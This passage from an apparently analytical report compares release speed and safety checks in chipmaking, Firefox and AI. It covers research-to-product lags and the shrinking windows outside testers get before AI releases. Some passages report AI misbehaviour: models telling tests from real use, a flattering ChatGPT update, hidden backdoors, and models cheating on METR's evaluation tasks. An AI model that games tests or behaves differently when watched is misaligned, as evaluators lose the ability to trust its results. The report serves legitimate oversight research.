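Here T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and A is a constant for the process. E is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs in order to take the damaging step. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in normal use removes A and leaves the acceleration factor:

acceleration = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

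For example, the activation energy might be 0.7 electronvolts, with customers running the chip at 55°C and the test run at 125°C. In kelvin the temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15, so their reciprocals differ by about 0.000536. Multiplying that by E/k, which is about 8,123, gives 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 78. A 1,000-hour test, which takes six weeks, is therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or almost nine years.

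Chip makers commonly run this test on 231 chips and allow no failures. If all survive, the maker can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would fail in the equivalent period.

This calculation depends on knowing the failure mechanism and the law it follows. Engineers have taken failed chips apart, identified the processes responsible and measured the activation energy of each. A modest error in the activation energy changes the result greatly. If the true value were 0.6 electronvolts, the factor would be 42 and the test would represent less than five years of use. For a process with an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts, the test would represent only about nine months. The mechanism must also be the same at both temperatures. If the test is hot enough to melt a part, engineers can't use it to predict how that part ages at 55°C.

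Heat tests don't help find other kinds of faults. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, because a table built into the chip lacked a few entries. Years of heat testing would not have revealed the error, because the chips were working as Intel had built them. Intel offered free replacements and took a $475 million charge.

### Firefox goes from yearly to six-weekly releases

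Heat can't bring out software faults sooner, because software has no activation energy, and most of its faults are design errors like the Pentium's. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, still cut the time between major releases from about a year to six weeks in 2011, partly to keep up with Google's Chrome. It argued that small, frequent releases improve quality.

*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared two versions from the old system with five from the new one. Users reported about as many bugs per day as before, and the number of crashes per day did not change significantly. Developers fixed bugs faster, in a median of 6 days instead of 16, but they fixed a smaller proportion of the bugs found during testing. The new versions also crashed after less time in use, though Khomh and colleagues could not tell whether this was due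 to weaker testing or to one or two serious bugs.

Faster fixes did not always reach users sooner. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on Integration Delay* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) measured the time between a developer finishing a fix and Mozilla including it in a release. The median was 50 days longer under rapid releases. This is compatible with the finding by Khomh and colleagues, who timed only the repair that came before this wait.

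Testing changed much more than the bug counts did. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) analysed 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests. Testers used almost 1,100 different tests on Firefox 4, 270 on Firefox 5 and 100 on Firefox 12. The number of testers fell from 6,010 across the older releases to 105 across the newer ones, and Mozilla had to hire more contractors. The remaining testers ran more tests per day and concentrated on the parts of Firefox most likely to break. A Mozilla quality engineer considered the narrower scope a great strength.

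Mozilla dropped about nine-tenths of its tests without a clear rise in bugs, partly because each release contained fewer changes and partly because users did much of the testing. A new feature went first to about 100,000 contributors and developers, then to about a million people, then to 10 million, and finally to more than 100 million. The time between releases shrank far more than the time each feature spent in testing. A new version came out every six weeks, but each stage also lasted six weeks, so a feature spent 12 to 18 weeks with testers.

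In a staged rollout, engineers release software to a growing share of users. They call the earliest stage a canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example of a faulty update that fails on 20% of the requests it handles. If engineers send it only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, and they can detect the fault by comparing those requests with the rest. They then roll back, returning everyone to the previous version.

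*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, recommends that a company try new software on its own staff first, then on a few customers, then gradually on more. It also recommends an emergency stop and a rehearsed recovery plan. Three months earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had sent a faulty update to its Windows customers all at once. It withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but around 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand because they could no longer start.

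Staged rollouts are harder to justify when the update repairs a security flaw, because everyone still waiting for it is exposed. CISA warns that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, then attack systems that lack the patch. Google's threat researchers estimate that the average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest figure at −7 days, meaning that attacks on average began a week before a patch existed.

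The average can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 10 and 20 days after theirs, the average is −10 days, although prompt patching would have protected people from two of the three. The security company Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median instead. In its latest figures, half of the flaws that reached CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities did so within 5 days, down from 8.5. Attackers exploited only 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, but that is at least eight times the 2022 rate.

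Defenders are slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to patch flaws in internet-facing equipment such as firewalls, and fully fixed only about 54% of them. Faster releases do help users update sooner. Within four weeks of a rapid release, half of Firefox's crash reports came from the new version, while Firefox 4 took nine weeks to reach that share. But about a fifth of users stayed on old versions for a long time, many of them in companies that could not keep up with the updates.

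### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

Four things let these industries speed up without a large loss of safety: known failure mechanisms, reversible releases, monitoring after release, and an authority that could refuse a release. None of the industries had all four. Mozilla had no regulator and no general law describing how software fails, but it could observe crashes and send out fixes. Chip makers cannot remove a fault from a chip once it is made, but they understand how chips wear out.

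AI developers mostly don't know the mechanisms that make their models fail. They know some recurring weaknesses, such as following instructions hidden on a web page, and can test for those repeatedly. But they have no equation to convert a thousand hours of testing into the equivalent of nine years of use. Bengio and colleagues found that some AI models can distinguish a test from real use, which a chip cannot do.

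A company that runs a model on its own servers can reverse a release by restoring the previous version for everyone at once. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, and the company began rolling the update back three days later. A rollback doesn't undo harm the model has already done, however. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and the developer cannot recall it.

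Monitoring of AI is partly in place. A company that hosts its model can examine far more of its product's use than a drug maker can, and sooner, but it can't monitor downloaded copies this way. It can also observe conversations more easily than their effects. Health authorities could detect myocarditis as a vaccine side effect because they knew how many doses doctors had given, had medical records for many recipients, and knew how common the condition was without the vaccine. Nobody has comparable records of what happens to people who follow a chatbot's advice, or of how often the same harm would have occurred anyway.

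AI mostly lacks a regulator that can refuse a release. The FDA could insist on two months of follow-up for the Covid-19 vaccines because no company could sell one without its permission. In the United States, no agency has to approve a frontier model before release. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but companies do not need its approval to release one. China comes closer. Providers of public chatbots there must pass a security assessment and register, although much of the assessment concerns prohibited content. The dispute over drug deadlines suggests that the legal power to refuse may not be enough. The FDA could have refused any of the 88 drugs it approved near a deadline, but part of its funding depended on finishing reviews on time.

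## How quickly do AI research findings reach products?

The first paper on the transformer appeared in 2017, and Google put transformers into its search engine a little over two years later. Many people now claim that AI findings reach products within months. A post on the website Doocs, for example, says the gap has "shrunk to months" from the five years between the transformer paper and ChatGPT's success in late 2022. That comparison uses a different end point for each period. The five years are counted to the first transformer product that almost everyone had heard of, rather than to the first sizeable one, which was Google's search engine.

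### Eight findings and the products that used them

On 12 June 2017, Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It lets a model relate every word of a text directly to every other word, whereas earlier designs worked through the text in order. On the same day, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind posted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In their method, people choose the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the second model rates highly.

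Mixture of experts splits a model into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each word, so the model can grow without needing much more computation to run. A Google team published the version for large language models in January 2017. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Google researchers published in 2022, helps a model solve more problems by including worked examples in the prompt that spell out the intermediate steps. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. Its starting date in the table is that of *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

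The three findings from 2025 are more specialised. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, showed that an optimiser called Muon works for large language models. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's numbers at each step of training. Alibaba's Qwen team published gated attention, a small filter inside the transformer, and GSPO, a more stable form of reinforcement learning.

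| Finding | Paper | Early product | Lag in completed months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 June 2017 | Google Search, 25 October 2019 | 28 |
| Learning from human preferences | 12 June 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, 27 January 2022 | 55 |
| Mixture of experts | 23 January 2017 | Microsoft Translator, 22 March 2022 | 61 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 28 January 2022 | OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 31 |
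| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 5 February 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, 6 May 2024 | 3 |
| Muon for large models | 24 February 2025 | Kimi K2, 11 July 2025 | 4 |
| Gated attention | 10 May 2025 | Qwen3-Next, 11 September 2025 | 4 |
| GSPO | 24 July 2025 | An update of Qwen3, 21 July 2025 | Product came 3 days earlier |

Somebody may have used a finding earlier without announcing it, so each lag is an upper limit for that paper.

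The four older findings took between 28 and 61 months to reach a product, and the four newer ones took less than five. Much of the apparent drop around 2023 comes from the choice of examples. The older findings made new kinds of product possible, while most of the newer ones improved kinds that companies were already selling. In all four recent cases, the company that wrote the paper also made the product, so the lag depends partly on when the company chose to publish. The table also can't yet include a finding from 2025 that will take five years to reach a product.

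Findings also move between organisations within months. Keller Jordan and collaborators described Muon in December 2024, seven months before Moonshot used it in Kimi K2. Alibaba used DeepSeek's version of reinforcement learning in its Qwen2.5-Math models seven months after the *DeepSeekMath* paper.

Several of the lags change a lot if a different reasonable start or end date is chosen. According to OpenAI's later documentation, the InstructGPT models on sale in January 2022 had learned by imitating highly rated outputs. A model trained with full reinforcement learning from preferences went on sale only in November 2022, and counting to that release makes the lag 65 months instead of 55. Starting the reasoning lag from *STaR*, a March 2022 paper in which a model learned from its own correct solutions, would lengthen it from 3 months to 25. The lag for chain-of-thought prompting could be counted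 as zero, because anyone with access to a large model could use it on the day the paper appeared.

Some of the long lags have a technical cause. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little or not at all in small training runs and only become useful in large ones. In an invented example, mixture of experts makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company that tested such an idea in 2017 might reasonably have dropped it, then returned to it once its training runs had grown. Safety researchers who follow only the newest papers would then miss the idea when it reached a product.

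So the claim holds for refinements to models that companies already sell, but not for the older, more basic ideas in the table.

### The Deployment Atlas

*The Deployment Atlas*, from gentic.news, is the first attempt at a proper dataset of the lags between AI research and deployment. It lists 49 techniques with an origin paper for each and pairs them with products. Its fastest deployment took 583 days, from the paper on YaRN, a method for making a model handle longer texts, to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. If no finding had ever reached a product sooner, the claim that findings reach products "within months" would be false.

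The YaRN paper appeared on 31 August 2023, and DeepSeek-V2 used the method 249 days later, in May 2024. Llama 4 came out on 5 April 2025, 583 days after the paper, but it is unclear whether it is a good example of YaRN's adoption, because Meta's launch announcement described the family's long-context design under another name, iRoPE.

Other techniques in the Atlas reached products even faster. Google researchers published grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, on 22 May 2023. Meta used it in the largest Llama 2 model, released 57 days later. Latent diffusion, a method of generating images, appeared in a paper in December 2021 and reached the public in Stable Diffusion 245 days later, in August 2022. The Atlas also dates rejection sampling, in which a model trains on the best of its own answers, to July 2023 and notes that Llama 2 used it. Meta released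 Llama 2 that month, so this entry alone contradicts the 583-day record.

Some of the Atlas's origin dates are also too late. It dates reinforcement learning from human feedback to March 2022, five weeks after OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its paid service. It dates the speech recogniser Whisper to December 2022, although OpenAI released the model in September. It calls an August 2024 paper from Google DeepMind the basis for "o1-style reasoning models", but OpenAI released o1-preview five weeks later, so it must have been working on the idea already.

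A likely explanation is that the Atlas often pairs a technique with a recent well-known model rather than with the first product to use it. For its slowest case, the Atlas lists Kimi K2.6, which used mixture of experts nine years after the origin paper, but Microsoft Translator had used it after five. If the Atlas listed the first products, several of its entries would support the claim that its headline figure seems to refute. Its newest technique dates from August 2024, so it doesn't cover findings from the past two years.

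### Why the true lag is hard to see

All of these figures start at publication, but companies can use a finding before they publish it. The measured lag is therefore

measured lag = (release − discovery) − (publication − discovery).

If a company discovers a method in January, releases a product with it in October and publishes in December, the true lag is nine months, but the lag measured from publication is minus two months. GSPO is a real example. Grouped-query attention may be a milder one, since Meta trained the Llama 2 models between January and July 2023 and could have chosen the design before Google's paper came out.

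Companies also keep some findings to themselves. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, broke with this practice in November 2026 by publishing the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to do so. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

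On 4 December, Anthropic responded with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. The curve shows a part of the lag that is usually hidden. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), it includes an unreleased internal model from August 2026 with a loss of 0.238, almost level with the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released. Fable 5.1, which it released that August, had a loss of 0.248. Anthropic thus had methods good enough for that level of prediction before customers could use a model that reached it. Outsiders can only guess what those methods were. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov tried to infer from the curve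 which models had benefited from new training methods.

Counting only successful ideas makes the lag look shorter than it is, as it does in the older industries. *Attention Is All You Need* is a standard example because it succeeded. *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* looked at AI papers more broadly and found that 4% became patents and 18% reached code repositories, where programmers share software. The study used survival analysis, which keeps papers that nobody has taken up yet in the calculation. With those papers included, the lag was about 5 years from paper to repository in computer vision and language processing, and 10 to 15 years from paper to patent.

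The five-year figure for reaching a repository and Llama 2's 57 days measure different things. A paper that a leading company wants can be in a product within two months, but an ordinary AI paper will probably never reach one.

### How often companies release models

The frequency of model releases does not show how quickly research findings reach products, because a company could release a new model every week and build each one on ideas from 2017. People nevertheless often cite release frequency to support the claim that findings reach products within months.

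Published intervals between model releases vary widely depending on what each count includes. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship models from seven companies. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that the company's software generated from public sources, covers 223 models from ten companies. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, counted 149 foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses) released in 2023.

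| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto, flagship models | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days (to 16 July) |
| Keenable, all tracked frontier models | 17.4 days | 6.6 days | 4.3 days | 3.9 days (to 31 July) |
| Stanford HAI, foundation models | 2.4 days | | | |

For 2023, the interval ranges from 2.4 to 38 days, depending on the count. The counts also differ on the latest trend. In Segreto's count, the rate of releases rose by more than three-quarters between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while in Keenable's it rose by about an eighth.

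An industry-wide interval shrinks whenever another company enters the count, even if nobody works faster. If companies release models every g₁, g₂, … days, the average interval between releases from any of them is

1 / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …).

If one company releases every 60 days, the average interval between releases across the industry is 60 days, but with six companies releasing at that rate it falls to 10. Segreto therefore calls the shrinking industry interval "largely a composition effect" and notes that four more companies would shrink it further.

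Figures for individual companies suggest that composition explains less of the trend than that. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. At those rates, the two companies made up a little over half of Segreto's releases in both 2024 and 2026, so newcomers can't account for most of the change between those years. Composition does explain why the industry figure is 8 days even though neither of the two leaders releases nearly that often. Google's gap widened in 2026, however, and by mid-July Meta had released no frontier language model for fifteen months.

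Anthropic's biggest releases of 2026 were more than 29 days apart. 机器之心 lists Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in August and Opus 5.5 in September, or one every seven or eight weeks. A customer who used only the Fable models waited about two months for Fable 5.1. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a similar interval for the start of the year, 61 days between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

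Companies can release models more often without making faster progress. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by two points a month. With a release every six months, the public version is on average six points behind, and with monthly releases it is one point behind. Switching to monthly releases therefore gives the public a one-time gain of five points, even though research is no faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes a version of its analysis that draws a straight line between record-setting models, to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. Keenable also tracked only the models that took the lead on one benchmark index. The average time between these models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

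The time between releases accounts for a small part of the lag from discovery to deployment. A finding that is ready at a random moment waits, on average, half that interval. When Anthropic's interval fell from 116 days to 29, the average wait fell from 58 days to about 15. That saves about six weeks, which hardly matters for a finding that takes five years to reach a product but is a third of the time for one that takes four months.

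### What makes the cycles short

In most industries, a company needs a way to manufacture a new product, such as a production process for a drug or a factory line for a chip, before it can sell the result of its research. At an AI company, researchers test ideas on small versions of the models it sells, using much the same code and the same kind of computers. If an idea works, they add it to the next large training run.

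Many findings don't need a new large training run. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at reasoning, coding and following instructions, and they can repeat this stage on a base model they already have. The successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly the same loss, and 机器之心 reports that they scored 127 and 142.5 on that index. A reinforcement learning method like GSPO can therefore go into the next update, whereas a new design such as gated attention usually has to wait for a new base model.

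Delivery is fast too, because the new model replaces the old one on servers that customers already use. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. Nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models there moved to the newest one within two months. By comparison, Epoch AI notes, a new version of Apple's operating system took about five weeks to reach half of eligible iPhones and about five months to reach 70%. The move is less complete among people who don't pay. In April 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription, and most of the others used weaker models.

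Approvals add little time because AI companies mostly don't need them, whereas cancer drugs spend about seven years in trials and review. AI companies' own safety tests can still cause delays, but the companies decide how long those tests last.

Competition discourages waiting, and Segreto argues that a company that slows down loses customers within a quarter. Segreto also points out that the time from discovery to deployment has shortened recently partly because companies now release improvements in small steps instead of saving them for a yearly flagship, a change they can make only once.

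The short cycles would matter less if AI improved mainly through bigger computers, because data centres take years to build and their construction is visible. In the December article, Kaplan argues that the main source of capability growth in recent years has been algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability from less computation. As evidence, Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. Kaplan also thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all require it.

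Estimates from outside Anthropic agree that AI training is becoming more efficient but differ on how quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, training an equally capable model a year from now would take about a sixth as many operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a much lower figure. They trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. Their test leaves out reinforcement learning, anything the companies kept secret and most of the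 gains that appear only in large runs, so it probably understates progress at the frontier.

Patel and Han's result suggests that any table of techniques is incomplete. If better data brought most of the gain, much of the progress came from work such as filtering web pages, which rarely has a name or a single paper. Nobody can date its discovery, and outsiders may notice it only when a stronger model appears.

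### The same start and end points for AI and older industries

A fair comparison has to use the same two events on both sides. The historical figures allow four such comparisons.

| From | To | Earlier technologies | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | First commercial product | 7.0 years on average (Mansfield) | 2.4 to 5.2 years for the four older findings, mostly under 8 months for newer ones |
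| Working prototype | First sale | 18 years, median (Gross and colleagues) | 2.4 years for the transformer |
| Published paper | Patent | 10.5 years on average in human-computer interaction (Cao and colleagues) | 10 to 15 years |
| Launch | Use by 10% of Americans | About 8 years expected from past trends (Epoch AI) | Just under 2 years for ChatGPT |

AI research reaches products no faster than human-computer interaction research when measured by patents. The two figures are not fully comparable, because only the AI figure accounts for papers that nobody has used yet. Patents are also a poor guide to AI products, since a company can release a model without applying for a patent.

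ChatGPT's adoption was unusually fast, even though Epoch AI compares its individual users with a trend that counts households. The start date is also debatable here. Epoch AI points out that counting from GPT-3 would add two years, and counting from the earliest language models would make the process several decades long. The roboticist Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a technology needs decades to reach a later stage than wide use, where it has spread far enough to reshape the world's economy. Nothing in the AI record contradicts that yet.

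The comparison with Mansfield is the most relevant to safety research, but it needs two adjustments. First, Mansfield counted from the last academic finding that a product needed, whereas the AI table counts from the best-known one. InstructGPT also built on work from September 2020, when OpenAI used human feedback to train a model to summarise texts. Counting from that date cuts its lag from 55 months to 16. Second, Mansfield left out research by companies, but companies produced most of the findings in the AI table. Among findings with academic origins, latent diffusion, developed partly at a Munich university, took eight months. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler way of learning from human preferences, came from Stanford in May 2023, and the French company Mistral used it in a model that December.

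Those two cases are among the quick ones, and a survey like Mansfield's would include slower ones. But their lags of six and eight months are about a tenth of Mansfield's seven-year average, and well below the 4.2 years of the fastest industry in that survey. A safety researcher who starts work the day a paper appears can need longer than six or eight months to design, run and publish a study.

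## When are AI models tested for safety, and how has that changed?

Outside testers usually have to wait for a company to give them a model, so they can rarely start work when a research paper appears. In most documented cases since late 2024, they have received the model less than a month before release. Companies also test their own models, but most published figures are about outside testing.

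### Testing windows from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos 5.2

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists how long AI models were tested before release, where a developer or tester had published that information. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain mistakes. Each entry quotes the passage it relies on, usually from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities and safety tests.

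Most of the table's figures up to GPT-5.5 come from that list. The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from the Financial Times, as reported in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the length of testing, but it states that the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before release.

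Three newer models complete the table. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. METR's (2026) observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 are dated 23 September, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

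| Model | Released | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | Up to about 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or 3 weeks (METR) |
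| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
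| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | METR | Observations dated 47 days before release |

Testing windows shrank most between GPT-4o and o1-preview, in 2024. METR's windows then grew to three weeks for GPT-5, and METR still had two weeks with Mythos 5.1.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has lost testing time with Anthropic's models. It had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that it got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. It is unclear why Anthropic withheld that model, since the institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. Whether testing time has increased or decreased since 2024 therefore depends on the tester.

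The test lengths are only roughly comparable, because some count the days a tester had access and others count the days it spent working. As miclchen points out, many other models had outside tests of undisclosed length, so nobody knows whether the documented lengths are typical.

The time between the end of testing and the release also matters, because in a few days a company can postpone a release or tighten a filter but can't do much retraining. METR finished with o1-preview three days before release and sent OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before. According to the copy of its report on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, METR's seven days with GPT-4.5 began a week before release, which left hardly any gap. The 47 days for Mythos 5.2 left far more time for changes, though METR had studied only an early snapshot.

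### What testers complained about

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. According to The Decoder, people involved in the tests said they were less thorough and short of resources, and thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had also promised to fine-tune models (train them further on specialised data) to see whether they could help someone develop a biological weapon, but the Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the final versions.

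OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The newspaper was right that testers had lost a lot of time since GPT-4, but most of that loss had occurred by seven months earlier, when METR got only six days with o1-preview. Not every tester had just a few days with o3, since METR worked on it for at least 15. OpenAI's reply about checkpoints is difficult to check because, before release, only the company has both the tested version and the final one.

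In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported similar complaints. Some testers were getting days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and they soon reached its usage limit.

A usage limit can shorten a window as much as a deadline can. The time that a set of test runs takes is at least

days = (runs × tokens per run) / tokens allowed per day,

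where a token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a tester wants 1,000 runs of 5 million tokens each, and the developer allows 1 million tokens a minute, or 1.44 billion a day. The runs will take about three and a half days. If four testers share the limit equally, each needs 14 days, and a one-week window closes with half the runs done.

Money is also short. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would use unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

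Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks most of these problems arise because companies give testers access voluntarily. Testers therefore need to stay on good terms with the companies and lack the leverage to demand another week.

### The 20-day standard

The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, describes at least 20 business days, or four calendar weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially novel systems.

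Of METR's access windows whose length is known, only the one for GPT-5 may have met this standard. METR got access on 10 July 2025 and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so the window was exactly 20 business days if access lasted until release. METR sent its preliminary results on the 17th business day.

A shorter window does not prove that a company broke the Code. The word "most" allows exceptions, and the Code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to make the term concrete by proposing three access levels.

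| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including on checkpoints and on versions trained without refusals | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see the probability it gives to each word | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

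Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, less than the 20 business days included in even the lowest level, AL1, although it could read the model's reasoning.

Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time. A tester who can only ask questions has to estimate how likely an answer is by asking repeatedly. If the true chance is 10%, it takes almost 900 attempts to measure it to within two percentage points. With AL2 access, the tester can read the probability of a short answer directly. But deeper access also gives testers more to do, and some flaws are hardly visible from the outside. One example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently. Charnock and colleagues consider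 it very hard to find by questioning a model, even for testers who have all the training data.

Longer testing windows also have drawbacks. They can delay a release, and they take up the developer's staff time. The developer may also keep changing the model during those four weeks, so the testers end up reporting on a version that no customer will use.

### What a longer window buys

METR published a dated log of its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, which gives a good idea of where the time goes.

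Testers first have to get the model working with their own software. METR received a checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a version with visible reasoning a day later. OpenAI's interface had no option for requesting several answers at once, so each step used more tokens than usual, and METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit ever. METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training had given the model reasons to hide its reasoning. The most important answers arrived five days later.

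Testers next try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. A model needs surrounding software, called a scaffold, to run programs and keep track of a long task, and a poor scaffold makes a capable model look weak. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold, but under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The two sets of tasks differed slightly, and METR did not make a fully fair comparison during the evaluation. Still, a tester who had tried only the Codex scaffold would probably have underestimated the model badly.

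People then have to read the transcripts. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff reviewed those and confirmed 14. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3¾ hours to 2¾. Staff also reviewed many of the failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding those tasks brought the estimate back up to almost 3½ hours.

This reading has since become more important. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but trusted neither number.

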